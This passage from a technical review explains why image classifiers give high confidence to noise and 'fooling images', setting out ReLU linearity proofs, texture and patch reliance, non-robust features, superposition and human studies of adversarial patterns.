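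Noise with valid pixel values gives a clearer comparison. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing random values, then blurred them and stretched their contrast to fill the range from 0 to 1. They recorded the classifier's highest confidence in any class. They then used gradients to search near each noise image for one that raised this confidence, changing no pixel value by more than 0.3. Their four datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. The table shows average confidences.

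| Training collection | Real test pictures | Noise | Noise after the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 99.9% or more |

On all four collections, the networks were less confident about noise than about real pictures, though their average confidence in noise was still high on CIFAR-10, at 82.5%. Selected changes to the noise then raised the confidence to almost 100% on every collection, and the resulting images still looked like noise.

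### Networks that measure distance

A radial-basis-function (RBF) network, a much older design, did not give any digit more than 50% confidence for the noise of Goodfellow and colleagues. It compares a picture with stored examples and bases the scores on how close they are. In the version that Hein and colleagues analyse, the score of class *k* for picture *x* is

$$s_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl} \, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

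where *x*ₗ is a stored example, *α*ₖₗ is its weight for the class, and *γ* sets how quickly its influence fades with distance. If *γ* times the squared distance is 1, the exponential is 0.37; if it is 10, the exponential is only 0.00005. Far from all the examples, every score is therefore close to zero, and softmax divides the confidence almost equally among the classes. Hein and colleagues proved this and calculated how far away a picture has to be for the confidences to come within any chosen margin of an even split.

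RBF networks still make mistakes, but with low confidence. When Goodfellow and colleagues changed images of digits by 0.25 along the gradient, their RBF network mislabelled 55.4% of them. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with an average of 60.6% on unaltered digits.

The same dependence on distance makes these networks poor at recognising things. Moving a handwritten seven a few pixels to the left changes many pixel values, so the new picture can be far from every stored seven. A linear unit responds to any input in the right direction, however far out, which helps it recognise new examples but also makes it respond to nonsense. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper networks from units that respond less to distant inputs, but every version that resisted adversarial perturbations had a high error rate even on its training pictures. The standard designs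 remain in use because they are easier to train and generalise better.

### What happens as a picture gets brighter

Hein and colleagues proved that multiplying all the pixel values of nearly any picture by a large enough number makes a ReLU network almost completely confident in its classification. The multiplied pictures lie along a ray that starts at black and passes through the original.

The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as the same ReLUs output zero, the network computes one weighted sum of the pixel values per class, plus a constant. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible images divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions and the network uses a single set of weighted sums in each. Networks with convolution, average pooling or max pooling are also piecewise linear.

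The regions are also convex, which means that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it. A ray that has left a region therefore cannot return to it. As there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. If *α* is the number by which the pixel values are multiplied, the score of class *k* in this last region is

$$s_k(\alpha x) = \alpha m_k + c_k$$

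where *m*ₖ is the slope of the score and *c*ₖ a constant. Let *j* be the class with the steepest slope. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of its score gives

$$p_j = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq j} e^{-\alpha(m_j - m_k) + c_k - c_j}}$$

As *α* grows, every exponential in the sum shrinks towards zero, so the confidence in class *j* approaches 100%.

Suppose the scores of two classes rise with *α* at slopes of 0.30 and 0.25, and the class with the lower slope starts 5 points ahead. At *α* = 100 the scores are equal, and each class has a probability of 50%. At *α* = 200 the class with the higher slope leads by 5 points and has a probability of 99.3%, and at *α* = 300 its probability is 99.995%. A small difference in slope can therefore make the classifier nearly certain, even if the picture contains nothing that resembles the winning class.

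The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very mild requirement for a trained network. It covers almost every direction, with exceptions possible where the two steepest slopes are exactly equal. Dividing all the scores by a fixed number before softmax, a common way to correct overconfidence, does not help in the limit because the top score's lead still grows without bound.

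Real pixel values, however, are bounded. If a picture has even one fully bright value, multiplying it by an *α* above 1 makes it invalid, and the theorem does not guarantee high confidence within the valid range. Hein and colleagues took pictures of uniform random noise and looked for the smallest multiplier that brought the confidence to 99.9%. The median was 1.5 for the MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then reduced every value above 1 to 1. The networks still classified between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting pictures, depending on the dataset, with more than 95% confidence.

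This experiment closes only part of the gap, because clipping the values moves the picture off the ray. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 pushes about 88% of the values past full brightness, so a typical clipped picture from the CIFAR-10 test is mostly white with scattered darker or coloured dots. The experiment is good evidence that valid pictures of this kind can get high confidence, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

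The theorem also does not cover networks with layer normalisation, as Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard size for each picture, so the scores cannot grow without limit. Batch normalisation, which many convolutional networks use, takes its scale from the training pictures, so it does not limit the scores in this way. Rashid and colleagues also multiplied noise by 10,000 and gave it to standard networks. A confidence threshold that let through 95% of real test pictures also let through at least 99.4% of this noise.

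Vision transformers use layer normalisation, yet ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the three networks for Gupta and colleagues to fool with dots. The theorem therefore cannot fully explain fooling images. Bounded scores can still differ by 15 points, which is enough to give near-total confidence.

### Comparing classes without judging the picture

Nguyen and colleagues explained their results by what a classifier learns. Most classifiers are discriminative models, which learn only the probability of each class *y* given the picture *x*, or *p*(*y* | *x*). A generative model also learns *p*(*x*), which measures how likely the picture is to occur at all. The two are related by

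$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)}$$

where *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of the picture and the class occurring together. The division removes the information about whether the picture is likely. Suppose that a certain square of dots has a joint probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ with "lion", 10⁻⁵⁵ with "fountain", and far less with everything else. Both combinations are absurdly unlikely, but "lion" is 100,000 times likelier than "fountain", so *p*(lion | *x*) is 99.999%. Even a perfect calculation of *p*(*y* | *x*) could therefore give high confidence for a nonsensical picture.

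The penalty used to train a classifier depends only on the training pictures. Training therefore rewards boundaries that separate photographs of lions from photographs of fountains, but it doesn't directly constrain how the classifier labels other images. The boundaries still extend through the rest of the space of possible images, so every image there gets a label. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the region for a class may be far larger than the part its training pictures occupy, and that a synthetic picture inside the region and far from its boundary can get high confidence without resembling any of them.

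Ordinary training does nothing to prevent confident answers about strange pictures, but this does not by itself explain why the confidence should be high instead of moderate. A discriminative model could also learn to spread its confidence evenly away from the training data, as an RBF network does. According to the linear account, confidence is high because piecewise linear scores tend to keep diverging as images get further from the training data.

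Nguyen and colleagues expected generative models to be harder to fool, because a system could lower its confidence whenever *p*(*x*) was low. They did not test this, because generative models in 2014 could not yet handle ImageNet pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a small generative model that mislabelled 0.88% of unaltered MNIST digits and 97.5% after changes of 0.25 along the gradient. They concluded that a model can be generative and still fail to resist adversarial perturbations, but they used theirs only to label pictures, not to reject those with a low *p*(*x*).

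Knowing *p*(*x*) would help in principle, but experiments with estimates of it have had mixed results. Hein and colleagues cite reports that generative models can assign high probability to pictures quite unlike their training data. Rashid and colleagues tested a method that estimates how common the numbers in a network's second-to-last layer are among the training pictures. It rejected all of the noise they had multiplied by 10,000. With a CIFAR-10 network, it let through 38.0% of more realistic unfamiliar pictures, mostly from other collections, compared with 51.1% for ordinary confidence. With an MNIST network, it did much worse than ordinary confidence, letting through 47.7% instead of 10.9%.

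### Unfamiliar pictures that lower confidence

Networks often become less confident as pictures become stranger, although the theorem might suggest the opposite. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on rotated digits, noisy photographs, sketches and other material that differed from the training data. As the material became less familiar, the networks' answers often moved closer to one fixed answer, which was roughly the best possible guess without looking at the picture. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that guess is 10% for each class. The pattern held across eight data sets, for convolutional networks and for transformers that processed text.

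Kang and colleagues traced this cautious fixed answer to weaker signals inside the networks. Training adjusts each layer's weights to the combinations of numbers that training pictures produce. An unfamiliar picture produces other combinations, which the weights pick up less strongly, so the signal fades from layer to layer. The remaining signal comes mostly from constants that each layer adds regardless of the picture. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the constants alone produced nearly the same answer.

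Distance from the training data means something different in the two studies. Hein and colleagues increased pixel values without limit, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed what was in the picture and how it looked. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes both behaviours, with some networks extending their last linear piece and others falling back on a constant, depending on the design and the number of inputs. It adds that a plausible constant can be more dangerous because it arouses less suspicion. That concern applies more to a network that predicts a quantity than to a classifier, where an even spread of confidences is easy to spot.

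The cautious pattern did not hold when Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits along the gradient to mislead a network. The signals inside the network became larger than for ordinary digits, and its answers moved further from the fixed answer. They suggest that the search may align pictures more closely with the network's weights. The same could be true of fooling images, which a search also produces, but Kang and colleagues did not test any. It would explain how a network can be fairly cautious about most noise and still be almost certain about noise that a search has adjusted.

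Dot patterns can sometimes change a network's output without being selected to do so. Adding scattered pixels with extreme values to photographs strengthened the internal signals of a network that estimated people's ages and raised its estimates. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

### How linear trained networks are

If a network behaved exactly like a weighted sum between a real picture and its altered copy, its gradient would be the same at every point between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, checked this with a method that finds every point on a line where a network switches from one linear piece to another. They compared lines along the gradient direction with equally long lines in random directions.

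The altered pictures did not lie on the same piece as the originals. Even short lines crossed many pieces, and lines in the gradient direction usually crossed more than lines in a random direction. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the median ratio of gradient to random crossings was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ranged from 0.99 to 1.76. Crossing many pieces would matter little if the slope stayed about the same, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradients along the line. The gradients differed by more than 250% on average. They concluded that the central assumption of the linear account is false.

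In their comparison of training methods, networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations crossed up to five times fewer pieces than ordinary ones for the same change. These networks were more linear around real pictures, but also more robust. This complicates the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, since linearity alone cannot be the cause. It need not contradict the argument that many small contributions add up, because a linear function with small weights changes little when its input changes slightly.

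The measurements rule out a strict version of the account but not a looser one. A step along the gradient raises a score if the slopes along that line are positive on average, even if the rest of the gradient changes completely. The 250% figure compares whole gradients, not just the part along the line. Goodfellow and colleagues' single steps fooled their networks most of the time, so the initial gradient must have remained a useful guide. Sotoudeh and Thakur started from real pictures, so their results do not show how sharply a network bends between a black square and a square of dots.

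Mathematicians have since proved versions of the linear account for networks with random weights. The basic idea holds even for a score that is a single weighted sum of a picture's *n* values. When *n* is large, a random set of weights is nearly perpendicular to any given picture, so the score is only about 1/√*n* of what it would be if the two lined up. Changing the picture along the direction of the weights by about 1/√*n* of its overall size is therefore enough to reverse the sign of the score. For a picture with 150,528 values, that is a change of roughly 0.26%.

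Daniely and Schacham proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that changes of this order exist for most inputs to most random ReLU networks in which each layer is narrower than the one before, and that following the gradient finds them. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) showed that one step is enough in two-layer networks. With ReLUs, the same direction even works for different inputs. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the result in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) to networks with any fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths. They proved this by showing that the gradient hardly changes in a fairly large neighbourhood of the input. In extremely deep random networks, however, the output is almost constant, so small changes have no effect.

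A competing explanation uses only geometry. In a space with very many dimensions, most points lie close to any boundary that divides the space into sizeable parts, so a wrong label is nearly always nearby. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022), which extends the proofs beyond ReLUs, points out that this explains why adversarial examples are common but not why one gradient step finds them. Near-linearity explains both. However, the proofs apply to untrained networks with random weights, and Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. The measurements of Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest that they stay only loosely linear.

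The linear account also predicts that images that fool one network should fool others. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same pictures come to resemble the same weighted-sum classifier and therefore share its mistakes. They altered digits to fool a maxout network and gave them to other models. When both models were wrong, a weighted-sum classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for an RBF network. The proposal fits the regular patterns, which often fooled two copies of the same ImageNet network. It fits the dots much less well, because those made for one version of OpenCLIP almost never worked on another. The dots must depend largely on details that differ between networks, even if small contributions add up in the same way in all of them.

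## Which features in the patterns classifiers respond to

Some fooling images contain visible features of the labelled object. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that their evolved "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, their "starfish" combines the blue of water with the orange of the animal, and their "remote control" has a grid of buttons. On MNIST, patterns labelled 1 tend to have vertical bars, and those labelled 2 a horizontal bar in the lower half. Few people would name these objects unprompted, but once they know the label they can often guess why the network assigned it. Their guesses are weak evidence on their own, because someone who knows the label can find a resemblance in almost anything.

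Nguyen and colleagues argue that the evolutionary algorithm only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others. For a baseball, red stitching can be enough without a round ball, because red stitching is rare in other classes. Separate runs often produced quite different patterns for the same class, which suggests that a network responds to several such features for each class.

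Many of the patterns repeat one element across the whole picture. To test whether this was only a side effect of the CPPNs that drew them, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand. In many pictures the confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had added evidence, even though real photographs rarely contain long rows of buttons. They concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects, since repeating parts should have made a network that relied on overall structure less confident.

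The copies may have contributed much of the score even though the confidence dropped only slightly. If a class leads 999 equally scored classes by 15 points, removing a third of that lead lowers the confidence only from 99.97% to 95.7%.

### Textures and small patches

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks rely more on an object's shape or its texture. They used a computer program to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four convolutional networks then sorted 1,280 of these pictures into 16 everyday categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG16. ResNet-50 labelled the cat with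 elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence.

The preference for texture comes largely from the training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues made a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph had the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer helped predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on this copy chose the shape 81% of the time.

Their definition of texture covers fur and skin, but also a picture of many bottles side by side. By this definition, a grid of buttons is a texture too, and the evolved patterns consist mostly of texture, which these networks are biased towards.

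Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network can classify images using only local features. They modified ResNet-50 to compute class scores separately for each small square patch and then average them, so the result doesn't depend on where the patches are. With patches 17 pixels wide, the correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes for 80.5% of ImageNet test photographs, about the same as for AlexNet. With patches 33 pixels wide, this rose to 87.6%. An unmodified ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%, according to Geirhos and colleagues, so the arrangement of larger parts adds only about five percentage points to the accuracy of the modified network, called BagNet.

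Because BagNet adds up evidence patch by patch, five separate wheels count as stronger evidence for "bike" than one complete bicycle with two. Nguyen and colleagues inferred this behaviour from the repeated elements. BagNet's most informative patches also include things that are not part of the object. For the tench, a fish, they often show fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

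BagNet does well on ImageNet using only local patches, but ordinary networks could still work differently. To test this, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that preserved local texture but destroyed the layout. VGG16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also covered parts of a picture, separately and together. Covering one part hardly changed how much covering another affected VGG16's scores if the two were more than about 30 pixels apart. In deeper networks, distant parts interacted more, and the scrambling method did not work for ResNets. Local patches therefore explain VGG16's behavior better than that of newer designs.

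Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the emphasis on texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that forcing a choice between conflicting cues confounds the measurement. When they suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn, they found that convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape. Vision transformers and networks with modern training relied on it less. The pattern also varied by field, and models for medical images relied most on colour.

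This dispute is partly about terminology. A single button is a local shape, and a grid of buttons is a texture in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues. Either way, a pattern can score highly if it contains the right small pieces, even if they do not form an object.

### Confident answers from a few real pixels

People can recognise stitching and buttons, but Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that networks can also classify photographs from scattered pixels in which people recognise almost nothing. They removed pixels one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowered the network's confidence the least, and replaced them with the average value over all pictures. They then looked for the smallest set of pixels that still produced a confident answer. They call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong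 evidence for a class in parts of a picture that look meaningless to people.

On CIFAR-10, three convolutional networks needed less than 5% of the pixels on average, or about 51 of 1,024, to reach 99% confidence. One of them, an 18-layer ResNet, correctly labelled 95.2% of complete test photographs and 94.8% of the same photographs reduced to a selected 5% of their pixels. With a random 5% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing. Four people who looked at 100 of the photographs reduced to selected pixels got 19.2% right on average.

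The original network succeeds on the reduced pictures partly because the procedure kept the pixels that preserved its answer. Carter and colleagues therefore trained new networks only on the reduced pictures. These got 95.0% of the reduced test pictures right, compared with 51.3% for networks trained and tested on random pixels. The researchers concluded that the selected pixels carry real statistical signals about the class. However, the first network's label guided the choice of pixels, so the new networks could have learned to infer the label from which pixels were kept, instead of from something present in the original photographs.

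The results on ImageNet are easier to interpret. Inception v3, a convolutional network, needed 9.1% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence, and many of these pixels lay outside the object. They included the outlines of the plate and table for "pizza", bamboo for "giant panda", and sky for "traffic light". Such surroundings often appear with the object in photographs, so a network can use them and still do well on test pictures from the same collection. The same can happen with misleading cues in X-rays.

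The reduced photographs resemble SPOOF's pictures, with a few coloured pixels on a plain background, but their pixels all come from real photographs, usually of the correct class. They still transferred poorly. A second copy of the 18-layer ResNet, trained from different random weights, classified only 25.8% of the first copy's reduced pictures correctly. Poor transfer therefore does not prove that a pattern contains no real evidence, since two networks can rely on different parts of it.

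### Predictive features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that photographs contain many faint patterns that predict the class but that people do not notice. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled so that its average over all pictures is zero. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

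$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \, f(x)\,] > 0$$

where 𝔼 is the average over pictures. It is robust if this remains true after the worst small change *δ* to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta} \; y \, f(x + \delta)\right] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps a classifier predict the correct label, but small, deliberate changes to the image can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any predictive feature, robust or not.

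To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong. They chose a new class for each training photograph, added a small adversarial perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the photograph to that class, and stored the result under the new label. A picture that a person would call a dog might now be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

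The researchers made two versions of the set. In one, they chose each new class at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule, such as changing every dog to a cat and every cat to a frog. The table shows accuracy on the unaltered test photographs. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
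| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-rule version is the harder test. A network that learned from the visible content would label every dog in the test set "cat" and get almost everything wrong. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network reached 43.7%, so it learned a good deal from the perturbations, and what it learned also occurs in real photographs of the class.

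When the new label is chosen at random, the altered picture can contain a little visible evidence for it. Ilyas and colleagues cite a check by Gabriel Goh, who found that this evidence accounts for only a small amount of accuracy. They also cite a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls perturbations that do not directly use features of the data "adversarial bugs". Non-robust features are therefore not the only cause of adversarial perturbations.

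Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training pictures so that they mainly contained the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with considerable resistance to perturbations, which suggests that much of the weakness to perturbations comes from the training data. All of these experiments started from photographs, so they show which features a fooling image could contain without establishing that a square of dots contains them.

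### Recognisable pictures from adversarially trained networks

If faint features are responsible for unrecognisable patterns, a network that ignores them should produce better pictures. Adversarial training makes a network ignore many of them. In each training step, the computer first finds the small change that most increases the penalty for a picture, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty for the changed picture:

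$$\min_{\text{weights}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta} \; L(x + \delta, \, y)\right]$$

where *L* is the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pictures of lions are brighter than other pictures by 0.02 in thousands of scattered values and by 0.5 in the region of the mane. If the permitted change is 0.03 per value, it can reverse the faint difference but hardly affects the mane. Relying on the scattered values therefore raises the penalty, and training steers the network towards the mane.

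In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used gradients to raise a class score in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Each search started from a random, blurry picture with roughly the colours and layout of the class. This produced recognisable animals and objects without the penalties and blurring that had improved Nguyen and colleagues' gradient pictures. The same procedure also turned hand-drawn sketches of animals into fairly realistic images.

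Santurkar and colleagues' pictures scored better than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on one automatic measure of quality and much worse on another. Their Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier labels the pictures confidently, was 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN. On a measure of how closely pictures match the statistics of real ones, where lower is better, they scored 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN. The researchers suggest that the high Inception Score is partly due to transfer, since a picture made to raise one classifier's confidence can raise another's too. The classifier used to make the pictures was only 45% accurate, so recognisable pictures do not require a highly accurate classifier.

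The same kind of search therefore gives very different pictures depending on how the network was trained. Neither raising a score along the gradient nor using the ResNet-50 design always leads to static. The result depends heavily on which changes to a picture raise the score. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) describes the same contrast between meaningful features from robust classifiers and meaningless changes from ordinary ones.

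The gradients of ordinary networks may also be poor guides to what the networks use. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret, who showed that one can alter these gradients arbitrarily without affecting accuracy. This is possible because adding the same amount to all of a network's scores leaves its confidences unchanged, but changes the gradient of every score if that amount varies from picture to picture.

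Recognisable pictures do not prove that an adversarially trained network uses only sensible features. Carter and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-10 and found that it, too, confidently classified small sets of pixels that looked meaningless. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) notes that people tended to agree with adversarially trained models on pictures designed to make those models and ordinary ones disagree, but concludes that resistance to perturbations does not guarantee human-like categories.

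### Recognisable pictures from ordinary networks

Changing the search method can also produce recognisable pictures, even from networks without adversarial training. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used CLIP, the family of encoders that includes OpenCLIP, to search for a picture whose embedding was similar to a phrase's. Adjusting the pixels directly gave the usual noise-like patterns.

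One method builds the picture from many layers of different resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224. The computer enlarges the layers to full size, adds them together and adjusts them all at once. It also shifts the picture at random by up to 56 pixels and adds noise before each measurement, so a pattern has to work in many positions. After 100 steps, the results included recognisable volcanoes, city scenes and national flags.

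The layers have this effect because a pixel in a coarse layer controls a large area of the final picture, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients across that area. Noise-like gradients mostly cancel in this sum, while gradients that consistently point towards a brighter sky add up. The search therefore tends to build large structures first, though it can still produce static because the finest layer can represent any picture.

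Fort and Whitaker tested the method with and without its parts. Random shifts, noise and three encoders together gave the picture some structure, but it became coherent only with the layers. They judged quality mostly by looking at examples. Some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason, and Fort and Whitaker have no complete theory of why the method works. Another group adopted the layered method in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) because pictures made by direct adjustment transferred poorly.

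An ordinary encoder can respond strongly both to a coherent picture of a volcano and to noise, so an unrecognisable fooling image does not show that a network has learned nothing about what objects look like. A search that only maximises the score usually finds noise, probably because far more noisy images score highly and small changes to an image lead to them. Fort and Whitaker tested CLIP encoders rather than classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, so their result may not fully apply to the networks in the earlier experiments.

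### Features that share neurons

Another explanation concerns how a network stores its features. A layer that outputs 512 numbers can represent 512 features by giving each an independent direction. Networks seem to represent many more by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This works as long as only a few features are active at once, as in most photographs.

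The cost is interference. If feature *i* has strength *aᵢ* and direction *vᵢ*, with every direction scaled to length 1, the network's reading of feature *j* is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_j \cdot v_i)$$

where *v*ⱼ · *v*ᵢ measures the overlap between two directions. Suppose that 200 unrelated features each overlap with "lion" by 0.05. Activating each of them at a strength of 0.1 adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 to the reading for "lion", as much as a lion feature at full strength. The picture then needs no lion-like content at all. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, except that the small contributions come from features inside the network instead of from pixels.

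Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 numbers. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks packed in more of them and became easier to disturb. Adversarial training reduced this packing, known as superposition. In an 18-layer ResNet, they estimated superposition indirectly, by training a second network to break the ResNet's signals into separate features. This worked better for adversarially trained versions, which suggests less overlap. In the last stage of the ordinary version, perturbations found by repeated gradient steps activated 2.8 times as many features as unaltered photographs. The researchers could not change superposition directly in the ResNet, so they could not measure how much of the network's weakness superposition causes.

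Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used artificial data to predict the best perturbation from the overlaps between features alone. Perturbations found by gradient search matched the predictions closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. The experiments also suggest why perturbations transfer between networks. When the features in the data were independent, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of perturbations transferred. When strong correlations in the data made the networks arrange the features in nearly the same way, 98% transferred.

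Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on small photographs, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. In one example, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two numbers and 0.16 when it had ten. The close match comes from a severely restricted network whose accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for the wider one. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary.

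### Predictions that separate the explanations

The accounts of textures, patches and overinterpretation mostly concern the information a network can use in ordinary photographs. They are compatible because they all describe a classifier that adds up local clues and does not need a complete object. The accounts based on non-robust features and superposition disagree more sharply. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a successful perturbation contains features that also predict the class in photographs. If interference is responsible, the perturbation can activate many unrelated features whose overlaps happen to raise the target class's score.

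The relabelled training set does not settle which account is right. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can explain it as well, because a perturbation that exploits interference still activates combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn. Both accounts can also explain why adversarially trained networks produce clearer pictures. The networks may use fewer faint features, or their features may overlap less.

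A more direct test would change one suspected cause while holding the other fixed. According to the superposition account, a network with enough room for all its features should resist perturbations even if the photographs stay the same. Stevinson and colleagues found this resistance in their artificial task, where all 1,000 attempts to fool a network without superposition failed. But every input value in that task was evidence for exactly one class, so the data contained no faint, misleading features for an attacker to exploit. In their vision transformers, perturbations still succeeded when the last layer had as many numbers as there were classes, although they no longer followed the overlaps closely. These perturbations could have succeeded because of faint features in the photographs or interference in earlier layers.

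Neither side's experiments used patterns made from scratch, but the earlier results on transfer give some indication of what classifiers respond to in them. Regular patterns often fooled a second copy of the same network, which suggests that these patterns contain clues also found in photographs of the class. The dots made for OpenCLIP almost never transferred to other networks. They also rarely worked after slight cropping, although a classifier should still recognize a piece of stitching or a row of buttons after such a change. The dots therefore seem to depend mostly on details of one network, but this is uncertain because Carter and colleagues' real pixels also transferred poorly.

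To check this, one could adapt the relabelling experiment by training a new network only on dot pictures, each labelled with the class it was made for, and testing it on real photographs. Accuracy well above guessing would mean that the dots contain evidence about real objects. If the network did no better than guessing, but the same test worked with the regular patterns, that would favour interference or some other quirk of the original network.

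## Whether people see the same objects in the patterns

A fooling image is defined partly by the claim that people recognise no object in it. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, noted that researchers often asserted this but seldom tested it. They showed about 200 people online 48 of the regular patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. They told the participants that a machine had given the pictures surprising names, and asked them to guess the names.

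People chose between AlexNet's label for each pattern and the label of one of the other 47 patterns. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and preferred it for 45 of the 48 patterns. They could have done this from colour alone, since a golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. A second group therefore chose between AlexNet's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", and still tended to prefer the first for 71% of the patterns. Other groups saw all 48 labels at once. The results were similar whether people were told to guess the machine's answer or asked "What is this?"

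Zhou and Firestone also tested people on eight pictures of evolved static. People saw all eight together, with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and picked the static that matched best. 81% of people beat chance, and they improved with practice. The static may have had some visible features, because Zhou and Firestone point out that a close look often reveals a small object-like shape near the middle.

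### Two ways of counting agreement

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people did better than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the network on average. The table shows both measures. Its last three rows are for visible adversarial perturbations.

| Test | Chance | People above chance | Mean agreement |
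| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular patterns, 2 labels, one random | 50% | 98% | 74.2% |
| Regular patterns, network's top 2 labels | 50% | 91% | 61.6% |
| Regular patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 2.1% | 88% | 10.1% |
| Regular patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2.1% | 90% | 10.0% |
| Static, 8 pictures | 12.5% | 81% | 29.0% |
| Altered digits, 9 labels | 11.1% | 89% | 16.0% |
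| Photographs with noise in one corner, 2 labels | 50% | 87% | 73.5% |
| Computer models of objects with altered textures, 2 labels | 50% | 83% | 59.6% |

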